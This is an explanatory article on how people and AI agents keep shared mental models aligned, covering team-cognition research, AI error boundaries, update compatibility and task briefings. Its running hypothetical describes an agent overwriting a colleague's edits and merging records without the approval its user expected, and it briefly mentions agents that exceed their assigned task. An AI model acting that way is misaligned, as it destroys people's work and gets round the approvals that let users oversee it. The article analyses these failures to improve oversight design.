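# How humans and AI agents keep shared mental models aligned during joint work

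## What a person and an AI agent need to understand in common

An AI agent here means an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, on a person's behalf or alongside them. When a person and an agent work on the same job, each acts on an understanding of the goal, the progress so far and what the other will do next. Psychologists who study teams call this understanding a mental model. Partners have a shared mental model when their models are compatible enough for them to predict each other's actions and coordinate their own. The idea grew out of research on team training around 1990. Researchers who study human-AI work have since adopted it, though they disagree about how much of it applies there.

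In a hypothetical case, the manager of a small charity asks an agent to remove duplicates from the donor list before Friday's mailing. She means identical rows, but the agent merges all entries with the same surname and address, so a mother and daughter who both donate become one donor. A colleague has spent the afternoon correcting addresses in the same file. The manager knows this but the agent doesn't, and it overwrites his corrections with a cleaned copy of the morning's version. The manager also expects to see a list of proposed merges first, because the agent produced one last month, but nothing from that session carried over. Each step is reasonable given the understanding behind it, but the list ends up worse than before.

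### Mental models, situation awareness and common ground

A mental model is the organised knowledge that someone uses to describe, explain and predict a system. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) takes this definition from earlier work on how people understand machines. A mental model simplifies, and it can be useful without being right. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press the clear key on a calculator many more times than they need to. The habit works every time, even though they don't really understand the device.

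In 1993, the team-training researchers Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that members of an effective team share four models. These cover the equipment, the task (its procedures and contingencies), the team's interactions (who is responsible for what and who talks to whom), and the teammates' knowledge, skills and habits. Later researchers mostly combine the four into a taskwork model of the job and its equipment and a teamwork model of the partners and their roles. When a person and an agent clean up a donor list together, for example, the taskwork model includes what counts as a duplicate donor, and the teamwork model includes whether the agent may merge entries without asking.

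Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Mica Endsley, the human-factors researcher who developed the concept, divides it into three levels, each of which depends on the one before: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, illustrate its loss with Eastern Airlines Flight 401. In December 1972 the crew became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the Florida Everglades. General knowledge of autopilots could not help them because they did not know the current state of their own. Andrews and colleagues likewise distinguish a mental model, which stays in long-term memory whatever the circumstances, from situation awareness, which arises when someone applies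 the model to what they perceive. The model shapes awareness by directing attention and filling in what nobody has checked.

Common ground differs from both of these ideas in that the partners also know what they have in common. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Their example is a piano duet, in which the players must coordinate content by playing the same piece, and process by matching each other's entrances, loudness and tempo. Grounding is the exchange that puts something into common ground. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes two people who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If the connection is unreliable, they may send several more messages before they treat the plan as settled. They need to understand each other only well enough for the purpose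 at hand.

Two partners can hold the same belief and still lack common ground. Suppose the agent did have a note that the colleague edits the donor file in the afternoons. If the manager did not know about the note, she would either waste time on a warning or hold the job back until evening. *Sharing time and goals in dyads* (van Rensburg, Santos and de Jong, 2023) argues more generally that partners may fail to act on similar models unless they know the models are similar. The reverse error, assuming common ground that does not exist, is probably more dangerous with an agent. The manager believed that she and the agent both knew about last month's practice, but only she remembered it.

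### Similar, accurate and compatible

Partners who agree may both be wrong. Similarity is how closely the partners' models match each other, and accuracy is how closely a model matches the facts, or an expert's judgement where the facts are hard to establish. Lim and Klein describe how team members who share a mistaken view of the priorities work together smoothly towards a secondary goal, with few disagreements that might alert them to their mistake.

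How much accuracy matters depends on the question. Andrews and colleagues give the example of passing on the right in a hallway, where either side would work as long as everyone expects the same one. But pilots who agree on how their aircraft flies can still crash if they are wrong. The donor list raises both kinds of question. The manager decides what "duplicate" means for this mailing, so the agent's reading only has to match hers. Whether the file has changed since the morning is a matter of fact, and she and the agent could agree on the answer and both be wrong.

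Compatibility is a looser requirement than similarity. Two models are compatible when the expectations they produce fit together, even if their contents differ. Stout and colleagues describe a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. Each must understand what the other needs to do their job, and when. For example, the pilot needs to recognise when the radar scope lacks some crucial flight information, so as to supply it to the officer, but probably does not need to know in detail how the radar works.

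An early study of bomber crews gives this some indirect support. According to Stout and colleagues, Hemphill and Rush tested B-29 crew members in 1952 on the duties of seven crewmates. Those who scored higher also received better ratings for their work as crews. They did not have to do one another's jobs in the test.

A person and an agent differ so much in the extent and kind of their knowledge that it makes little sense to aim for identical models. The manager, for example, does not need to know how the agent compares strings of text. In 2010, Jonker and colleagues offered a workable definition for both humans and machines, under which models are shared to the extent that they give the same answers to questions about the task and the team. For the donor list, the manager and the agent need to agree on only a few answers: which rows count as duplicates, who else is editing, and which changes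 need approval. The definition leaves out accuracy because accuracy is not a comparison between teammates. It is reasonable to use "shared" only for agreement, but accuracy should then be checked separately.

### What studies of human teams found

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), reported in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. In it, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how concepts from the task and from teamwork related to one another, and an algorithm turned the ratings into comparable networks. Pairs with more similar task or teamwork networks went on to coordinate, cooperate and communicate better, and pairs that did so performed better. Similarity had no significant direct link to performance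 and was related to it only through how the partners worked together, which statisticians call full mediation.

A second laboratory study by Mathieu's group, in 2005, had more mixed results. Lim and Klein report that teams with similar taskwork models tended to have better process and performance, but teams with similar teamwork models alone did not. The quality of the models, judged against experts, also had no significant effect by itself. But similarity and quality interacted for teamwork models, and the best teams had teamwork models that were both similar and high in quality.

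Lim and Klein's field study covered 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight conscripts assigned at random. Ten weeks after the teams formed, 548 soldiers and leaders rated how strongly statements about tasks and teamwork were related, and three army captains supplied an expert version. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six military tasks. Similarity among teammates' taskwork models and among their teamwork models both predicted the scores, as did accuracy, meaning how closely the models matched the expert version. The finding for similarity is firmer, because one earlier study of accuracy had a positive result and two had null results. The participants were all young men in the same training programme, which makes the teams easier to compare but the sample narrow.

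DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies with 3,738 teams. They included several forms of team cognition, among them shared mental models and transactive memory, in which members hold different knowledge and know who knows what. After correction for unreliable measurement, team cognition correlated at .38 with performance, which corresponds to about 14 percent of the variation in performance between teams. The correlation was .44 when people judged performance and .31 when it was scored objectively. The lower figure is the safer guide, because raters may score a team higher when they see its members agree. Team cognition also correlated at .43 with team processes such as planning and coordination.

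DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also asked whether cognition explains variation in performance that team process and cohesion do not. Process and cohesion together explained 11.6 percent of the variation, and adding cognition raised the figure to 18.4 percent.

The same analysis bears on whether partners should know the same things or different things. Complementary knowledge correlated at .44 with performance, against .32 for similar or accurate models. For team process, the correlations were .62 and .29. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis on a larger set of studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*. Complementary knowledge still had the stronger link to process, but similar or accurate models now had the stronger link to performance. Because the order for performance reversed with the new studies, it is a poor basis for preferring one kind of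 knowledge to the other. Both kinds were still positively related to results.

In DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's 2010 analysis, the correlation between performance and having similar and accurate mental models was .52 in project teams, which include engineering and research groups. It was .40 in decision-making teams and .25 in action teams, such as combat crews, where people must synchronise physical movements. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected the correlation to be highest in action teams. The result matters for office work with AI agents because much of the work that people now give to agents resembles that of project teams.

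This evidence doesn't prove that agreement causes success. Mathieu's group and Lim and Klein measured the mental models before the performance, which makes a causal link more plausible, but they did not experimentally change how similar the models were. Agreement and success probably influence each other, since teams that work well together talk more and come to agree as they go. Agreement also seems to matter more in some conditions than in others. In another meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler and colleagues (2021) concluded that team cognition matters most when a team gets little support from its composition, leadership, structure or technology. By that reasoning, a locked file and a firm approval rule would have prevented most of the charity's trouble, even if the two mental models had remained just as different.

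### What "model" can mean for an agent

The term "mental model" has no obvious meaning for a machine. Andrews and colleagues found no thorough treatment of the question in the literature up to 2022. They proposed a functional test, under which the concept applies to any expectations a system produces about its environment or teammates, if those expectations can lead to useful action in advance. An agent's model is then the set of representations that its actions depend on. In an agent built on a language model, these representations are found in several places.

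| Part | What it holds | How it goes wrong with the donor list |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer's standing rules and the person's request | "Duplicates" leaves the matching rule open |
| Context | The conversation, files and results that the language model can draw on at this step | The copy of the file dates from the morning |
| Stored memory | Notes that the software keeps between sessions | No note says that the manager wants to see merges first |
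| Plan | The steps the agent has set out for the job | The last step overwrites the original file |
| Learned expectations | Regularities that the language model acquired in training | A shared surname and address usually means one customer |

These parts differ in who can inspect them. The manager can read her own request and perhaps the plan, and she may be able to read the agent's memory if the product displays it. Nobody can simply read the agent's learned expectations, which are stored in the model's numerical weights, but the agent relies on them when the request is vague. Including a sentence in the instructions also does not make it part of the agent's working model, and the sentence has had no effect if the agent would have acted the same way without it.

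Andrews and colleagues reserve the word "model" for something long-lasting that can be run to give predictions. By that definition, an agent's learned expectations and stored memory qualify, while its context is closer to situation awareness. A wider definition that includes the context is more practical for joint work, because a stale file there produces the same wrong action as a false general belief. The strict definition is still useful as a reminder that knowledge may not last. A person who learns on Monday that a colleague edits the list in the afternoons will usually still know it on Thursday, but an agent will have that information only if something has stored it and the software loads it again.

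The teamwork half of the model used to be harder to build. Andrews and colleagues note in their review that an AI designed for one task generally makes no inferences about the people who use it. Designers who wanted such inferences mostly wrote them as logical rules. For example, a rule might let the system conclude that if Alice sees Bob pocket some cash, she knows he has it. These systems were brittle and did not scale well. They assume that designers must explicitly create every relevant capability, which was truer of systems at the time of the review than it is now. A language-model agent can learn who is responsible for what from a few sentences, without a module built for that purpose, but whether it then acts on that information needs to be tested.

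Some of an agent's behaviour is fixed, such as the commands it can issue or the points at which it must stop for approval. Because the agent will not adjust, there is one correct set of expectations about this behaviour, and the person has to learn it. Andrews and colleagues therefore argue that similarity between the person's and the agent's mental models is the wrong goal in these cases.

### Whether an agent can share a model or be a teammate

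Machines can pass the functional test, and Andrews and colleagues think the concept is worth pursuing for human-AI teams, though they acknowledge that it had little support in 2022. No study had quantitatively linked any version of the idea for people and AI to better team performance, and none had taken measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team. Gervits and colleagues had claimed the first empirical support in 2020, from a virtual task in which people worked with robots. But the shared model in that system linked the robots to one another, and the researchers did not elicit the human's model. Hanna and Richards had found in 2018 that shared understanding was associated with trust and performance when people worked with virtual characters, but they relied on participants' own ratings of that understanding. Andrews and colleagues also object to describing a shared model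 as a component that one machine can possess. Sharing is a relation between two models, so a developer cannot establish it by examining only the agent.

Researchers have done considerable work since then. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 empirical studies from 2007 to 2024 and found that shared mental models were among the topics researchers had concentrated on. They also judged the field fragmented, with many research questions based more on intuition than theory.

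Another objection is that researchers should study the team as a whole rather than the models inside each person or machine. Andrews and colleagues attribute to Nancy Cooke and colleagues (2013) the view that a team's cognition can be studied as a property of the whole team and consists largely in how its members interact. Cooke had earlier suggested questioning the team as a group, so that its usual habits of leadership and discussion shape the answers. Studying the whole team is attractive when some members are AI agents, because researchers need only observe whether the right information reaches the right partner in time, without deciding whether a language model has a mental model.

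Those who favour shared models can answer that expert teams often coordinate without speaking, an observation from Cannon-Bowers and Salas that started much of this research. Something must guide the team while nobody is communicating. The findings support both sides. Full mediation in the flight simulation supports the interaction view, since similar models were associated with better results only through better teamwork. The extra 6.8 points in the meta-analysis support the shared-model view, since knowledge explained some performance that measured teamwork and cohesion did not. The two views seem compatible in practice. Interaction builds the models and the models then guide interaction, so anyone designing joint work with an agent has reason to support both.

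Researchers disagree about whether to call an AI system a "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers should drop the word, because an AI system cannot live up to it and people who expect a teammate will be misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. A tool can still help in all the ways a teammate would.

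*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on research for military use, rejects his argument. It reasons that a soldier depends on a map or a helmet but doesn't have to coordinate with it, because it has no role of its own. An AI system with some autonomy and an interdependent part in the work does have such a role, and the report argues that the need for coordination grows as the technology becomes more capable. Soldiers have long worked with animals, so a team need not be all human, and its members need not have equal ability, responsibility or authority. The report still agrees that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of an effective teammate, and it notes general acceptance that a human should be in charge.

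Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, place the boundary at predictability. A pilot sets an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, because the autopilot's function is rigid and easy to verify. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a human wingman, and would want to know whether the drone will help when needed and understands the threats in the same way. These questions about a teamwork model arise for any machine whose next action a person cannot predict from its settings, including an agent with a vague request and write access to a file, whatever its makers call it. On this point the committee has the stronger argument. Shneiderman's warning about expectations still applies, because a person told to expect a colleague may assume common sense, memory or loyalty that the system lacks.

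Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, take a position between the two camps. They treat AI agents as designed systems that do not choose their own higher-order goals, not as people's peers. They still hold that people and agents must align goals and coordinate knowledge, much as employees do when their employer has largely set their aims. They add that an agent may also serve its designers' goals, such as profit, which the people working with it do not share. Calling the agent a tool tends to hide this possibility. If it does serve such goals, someone who assumes that its aims are simply those of the job has an inaccurate teamwork model, even if the two agree about the task.

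## Learning what the other can and cannot do

The charity's agent may match identical rows perfectly and still make mistakes whenever two relatives share an address. The manager needs a model of where the agent errs so that she knows which merges to check. An overall success rate is little help, because it is the same for every merge.

### The shape of an AI system's errors

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as a function that labels each input "true" or "false" according to whether the AI's answer to it is correct. The person's mental model is a second function that predicts these labels using only the features the person can see. Where the two functions differ, the person either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The person and the AI can also see different features. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which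 the records omit, while the AI has test results that the doctor hasn't seen. Errors that follow a rule in the AI's data may then look random to the doctor.

To study how people learn what an AI can and cannot do, Bansal and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that workers could not learn to inspect the objects themselves and could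 earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

One worker learned only gradually that Marvin erred on all small circles. After an early loss, she stopped accepting its answers on small red circles but kept accepting them on small blue ones, and lost money several times. She learned to override those too, slipped once more on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45. For most of that time, her model of Marvin's errors was too narrow, though distrusting every small shape would have made it too broad.

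Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors followed a simpler rule, with one combination of features, such as "red and square", rather than two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also tended to be lower when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider.

The predictability of Marvin's errors also mattered. In the basic version, Marvin erred on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. In two variants, it erred on 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others. The share of workers who made the best choice rose with practice in all three versions and eventually reached 100 percent. In a fourth version, where Marvin erred on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 percent of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50 percent.

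The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is right 85 percent of the time, accepting earns an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it is always right. Workers who computed everything gave up little, so they had little reason to learn the rule. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably excluded some who had tried and failed to learn. The comparison between versions is still useful. If an agent's failures are rare but unpredictable, a person must either check all its work or accept some losses. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate model can be better if its errors are easier to predict.

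According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors study of mental models in human-AI teams, little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether people mind errors in unexpected places. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

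The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents). The number of errors also had only a modest effect. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and up to 25 cents after five. However, participants had to write their own prompts, and some may have doubted their ability to do so. The average bid also measures only how much people rely on the tool, not whether they rely on it for the right diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool whose abilities are unlike a human's, such as a calculator, if they can see clearly what it does well.

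### Learning from experience

Workers in the assembly-line game learned immediately whether they had been right to trust Marvin. People get less feedback in ordinary work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents. The person caught 12 percent of the sub-agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. Agents caught many of the others, but the person could learn from those only if an agent reported them.

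People also carry their expectations of an AI assistant from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel planning and 90 percent for questions about pictures. Participants did ten items of each kind, in varying order, and estimated the assistant's accuracy as they went. Those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher.

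Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational for people to reset their expectations of an assistant completely between tasks. That seems too strict, because good work on one task is some evidence about a system's quality on another. But in their study, carrying expectations over misled people because the assistant's accuracy differed so much between tasks. A manager who has watched an agent write good thank-you letters may likewise expect too much of it when it merges records.

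Across the four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, people generalised an AI system's error to other AI systems more than they generalised a comparable human error to other people, apparently because they believed that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

With practice, though, people can judge an AI system fairly well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI systems answering questions together. People missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled on 1.7 percent, and their judgement improved over time.

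Developers can help users learn what an AI system does well and badly faster by telling them what they found in testing. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases, so that users know when to override it. Such descriptions are harder to write for a general-purpose agent because its developer cannot foresee every job. Its users can still write them for their own work, for example "check any merge where the first names differ".

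To decide who should do the work, people need to know where they themselves err as well as where the agent does, because they may do even worse on the same cases. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, call knowledge of each partner's relative strengths "complementarity awareness". In their conceptual framework, which they have not yet tested, people develop this awareness through feedback on performance. They also warn that if a person's mental models drift towards the AI's, the person may rely on it too much and contribute less of their own.

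### What early users believe about agents

People who have little experience with agents understand them by comparing them to something familiar. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with systems of several agents. Some described these systems as a team of experts, such as a product manager and an engineer, each with their own skills. One compared them to the trades on a building site, and to the front and back offices of a business. Others thought of the agents as software components, each a small function with a predictable output.

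The interviewees also described behaviour that does not fit these ways of picturing agents. Agents got stuck in repetitive loops, one agent's mistake fed into the next agent's work, and the system became harder to predict as the number of agents grew. Human specialists would usually notice that they were repeating themselves. Their job titles also reflect training, whereas an agent's title may reflect only a line in its instructions. Picturing agents as software is misleading too, because an agent may respond differently to the same request on two occasions. Naik and colleagues did not test anyone's beliefs against a working system, and all their interviewees worked for one company, so the study cannot show how common such mistaken beliefs are. But people who build these systems should understand them better than most users do.

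Users can also be wrong about what an agent can access. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in a workshop proposal called *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a user who thinks that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. That list keeps files out of a project's version history, and programmers often use it for files that contain passwords. It does not by itself stop an agent from reading them, so the user may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. This mistake is harder to correct through experience than a wrong belief about competence, because the agent's work may look perfect while the data leaks. The user therefore has to check the agent's permissions directly.

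### Why a more accurate version can make the team worse

What a person has learned about an AI system can become wrong when the developer updates it. Suppose a person and an AI system handle 100 cases, 20 hard and 80 easy. The old version gets 10 cases wrong, all of them hard. The person has learned this, so they do the 20 hard cases alone and accept the AI's answers on the rest. They make 2 errors on the hard cases, which are the team's only errors. The new version gets only 6 cases wrong, but all of them are easy. If the person keeps dividing the work the same way, the team makes 8 errors, 2 by the person and 6 by the AI.

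| Version and habits | Errors on 20 hard cases | Errors on 80 easy cases | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, person does the hard cases | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| New AI, person does the hard cases | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| New AI, person accepts everything | 0 | 6 | 6 |

New habits might not solve the problem. If the person accepts everything from the new version, the team still makes three times as many errors as before. The old version's errors were all of a type that the person could recognise and handle better. To get below 6 errors with the new version, the person would have to check many easy cases or find a narrower pattern in the mistakes.

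In a separate 2019 paper, Bansal's group showed that a more accurate update can hurt a team in this way. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old version was right on 90 cases and the new one is still right on 84 of them, so compatibility is 93 percent. Even a small loss of compatibility can do a lot of damage, because the person had learned not to check any of the 6 cases that the new version now gets wrong.

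The group proposes training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Developers can adjust the weight of this penalty, but a heavy weight may reduce accuracy somewhat. Even a compatible update helps the team only if the person learns that the AI has improved. For example, if the new version errs on only 1 case, and that case is hard, the team will still make 2 errors for as long as the person does all the hard cases alone.

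An experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests why habits outlast AI updates, although it did not study updates. The researchers compared each change in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy with the change prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. For the first observation, this change is the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error) minus the current estimate, divided by one more than the weight of the earlier belief, measured in observations. For example, someone who thinks the AI is 80 percent accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on nine observations, should lower the estimate by 8 percentage points after an error. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half the prescribed amount.

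Those participants saw the correct answer after every item. In the example of the 100 cases, only about one in 13 of the answers the person accepts is wrong, and the person may never find out which, so it is risky to rely on people to notice that an update has changed where an agent errs. A developer can announce the changes it knows about. Users can also keep a few finished jobs whose correct results they know and rerun them on each new version.

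### What an agent can infer about the person

The agent needs a model of the person too, including what they are trying to do and whether they have understood. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected data on how people think while they work with a partner. The 50 participants worked in pairs on the Map Task, a long-established exercise, and communicated by text. In this task, one person, the guide, has a map with a route on it. The other, the follower, has a map with only the landmarks and must draw the route. In about half the pairs, the guide could see the drawing as the follower made it.

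Chen and colleagues recorded the participants' thinking in two steps. When the drawing was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete, each person briefly said aloud what they thought the team's goal was, what their partner intended and what they themselves were doing. After the session, each person reviewed all their own actions, using a screenshot of each one and their nearest spoken answer as reminders. They explained every action and chose labels for their understanding of the goal, their partner's intent and their own reasoning. For example, they could label their partner as "understood and aligned" or "misunderstood or misaligned", and their own action as carrying out the plan or repairing a mistake. This produced 2,987 labelled actions. Because people chose the labels afterwards, some of the explanations may be rationalisations.

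The researchers then asked language models to predict the labels for a person's next action. They tested four models without further training (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen3 model with 35 billion parameters) and trained two smaller Qwen3 models on part of the data. The table shows the range of accuracy across models and the two kinds of pairs. Its last column gives the average share of test-session actions that had the most common label.

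| Label | Guides, four untrained models | Followers, four untrained models | Followers, trained Qwen3-4B | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team goal | 35–56% | 64–75% | 81–88% | 57% |
| Partner's intent | 34–58% | 67–76% | 84% | 65% |
| Own reasoning | 23–32% | 52–60% | 65–70% | 42% |

The models predicted people's views of the goal and the partner better than they predicted people's private reasoning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the conversation, in which people often reveal those views but may never mention their reasoning. They also suggest that followers were easier to predict because their thinking depended on the guide's explicit instructions, whereas guides planned and monitored without saying so. In a typical office job, the person who gives the instructions is more like the guide, so the agent probably has to predict the harder of the two roles.

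The accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with the last column. Always choosing the most common label for the partner's intent would be right about 65 percent of the time. That is close to the untrained models' results for followers and better than their results for guides, though we can only compare them roughly because the last column combines the two roles. The models also received the person's earlier labels as input, which an agent would not have in ordinary work. People labelled their partner as having misunderstood in only about 3 percent of actions, so a model could score well while missing every misunderstanding, even though these are what an agent most needs to notice.

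When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the person's actual labels, it became only slightly better at predicting the type of the follower's next action. Its accuracy rose from 56 to 58 percent in pairs where the guide could see the drawing, and from 59 to 61 percent in the other pairs. In an experiment on mutual theory of mind, researchers have tested the separate question of whether an agent works better with someone when it can infer their beliefs.

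Participants in the human pairs reported more alignment when the guide could see the drawing, but their routes were no more accurate. The average score was 0.65 with a visible drawing and 0.67 without. With only 25 pairs, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

ALMANAC does not cover the person's competence, but an agent also needs to know where its partner is likely to err. In the X-ray experiments, the person's errors were mostly slips, misread information about the state of the work, and inaccurate estimates. The person once gave the wrong data folder and once gave a measurement setting that was off by a factor of ten. In the third experiment, the person said no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent corrected this from the files on disk. An agent should therefore treat a person's statements about the state of the work as claims it can check, even when the person has the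 final word on the goal. For example, if the charity's manager says nobody has changed the file since the morning, the agent should still check when it was last edited.

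## Agreeing on the goal, the plan and the limits before work starts

An agent that is good at matching records can still do the wrong job if the request leaves out important details. When a charity's manager writes "Remove the duplicates from the donor list before Friday's mailing", she gives a task and a deadline but leaves the agent to decide things such as what counts as a duplicate and which copy of the file to use. She may not find out what it decided until the letters have gone out.

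### What a briefing should settle

Before work starts, the person and the agent need to agree on the deliverable, how to judge success, the constraints, the inputs and who does what. They also need to agree on which actions require approval, when the agent should stop and when it should report. The table shows an improved version of the manager's request, with a line added for each of these points.

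| What it settles | Added line | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | "Save the cleaned list as a new file and leave the current one unchanged." | The agent overwrites a colleague's corrections. |
| Test of success | "The rows you keep and the rows you remove must add up to the rows you started with." | A donor drops out of the list and nobody notices. |
| Constraints | "Remove a row only if every column matches another row. List near matches separately." | A mother and daughter at one address become one donor. |
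| Inputs | "Work from the live file on the shared drive, not a saved copy." | The agent cleans the morning's version of the list. |
| Roles | "Daniel is correcting the addresses. Don't change any yourself." | Daniel and the agent correct the same address in different ways. |
| Approval | "Show me the rows you want to remove, and wait for my answer before you save the new file." | A mistake in the matching reaches the mailing. |
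| Stopping | "Stop if the file changes while you are working. When the list is ready, don't start on anything else." | The agent finishes from old data, or goes on to reformat the phone numbers. |
| Reporting | "Send me what you have by noon on Thursday, even if it isn't complete." | The manager learns on Friday that there is no list. |

Writing all this takes a few minutes, which is too long for a job that anyone could redo in seconds. If the manager has time for only two or three lines, she should choose the ones that tell the agent things it can't find out for itself and that would cause serious problems if it got them wrong. For example, the agent could learn from the file's history that someone edited it at noon, but it can't look up how strict she wants the matching to be.

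An agent can break a written limit. If it must not change the current list, read-only access to that file is safer than a written instruction not to change it.

The hardest limit to set is which actions need approval, because people differ in what they want to approve. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a person works with a team of agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. Its developers labelled each type of action by whether a user could reverse it. Scrolling never needs approval, uploading a file always does, and a language model judges whether each button click does. When 12 people tried the system, several wanted to approve payments, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others preferred more approvals than were strictly needed.

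*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three arrangements: the user approves every action, a model decides which actions to allow, or the user writes standing rules beforehand. In the simulated day that participants supervised, the model allowed 8 of 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. But users may also want to approve some actions that are part of the task, such as booking a ride to the airport. A standing rule can record that preference, which a model can't infer from the task and the action alone.

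### How people brief a colleague and an AI

People already write longer briefings for AI than for each other. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals with long experience of AI tools to choose a project that would take a few months. Each spent 20 minutes briefing a new human colleague on it and 20 minutes briefing an AI, in varying order. The briefings for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

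Both kinds of briefing usually covered the project's purpose, goals, milestones and some open questions. For a colleague, participants described a direction and left the route open, which is the "compass" of the title. For the AI, they laid "railway tracks". All 16 specified the outputs in detail, half listed the sources the AI should use, and many set points at which it had to stop and check in. One designer wanted a daily report on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next.

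The interviews suggest this was because participants expected an AI to follow instructions to the letter and to carry on when it should stop and ask. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants also assumed that hiring had already established much of what a colleague knows. One said that if a person didn't know to visit the planning department about a home renovation, he shouldn't have hired them.

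Nobody carried out any of these briefings, so the study can't show that the longer ones work better. It records what experienced users believed about the models of the time, which the researchers described to them as Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Petridis and colleagues expect that as AI gets better at inferring what people want, people will have less need to give step-by-step instructions but will still need to communicate their goals and ways of working. That seems right, because a more capable agent needs less advice on how to compare two rows of a list but still can't deduce that Daniel is working on the addresses.

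Participants did not enjoy writing the tracks. Several said they often don't have a clear idea of what they want at the start, and they wished the AI would help them write the briefing, question the assumptions in it and point out what was ambiguous. One found a long list of instructions intimidatingly final, so she added points where the AI had to get her approval.

### Instructions and written specifications

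The manager's corrected request is still a one-way instruction. It is quick, but she can't tell from it whether the agent has understood her. She could instead use a written specification that people and agents consult throughout the work, edit a plan that the agent proposes, or name a procedure that they both already know.

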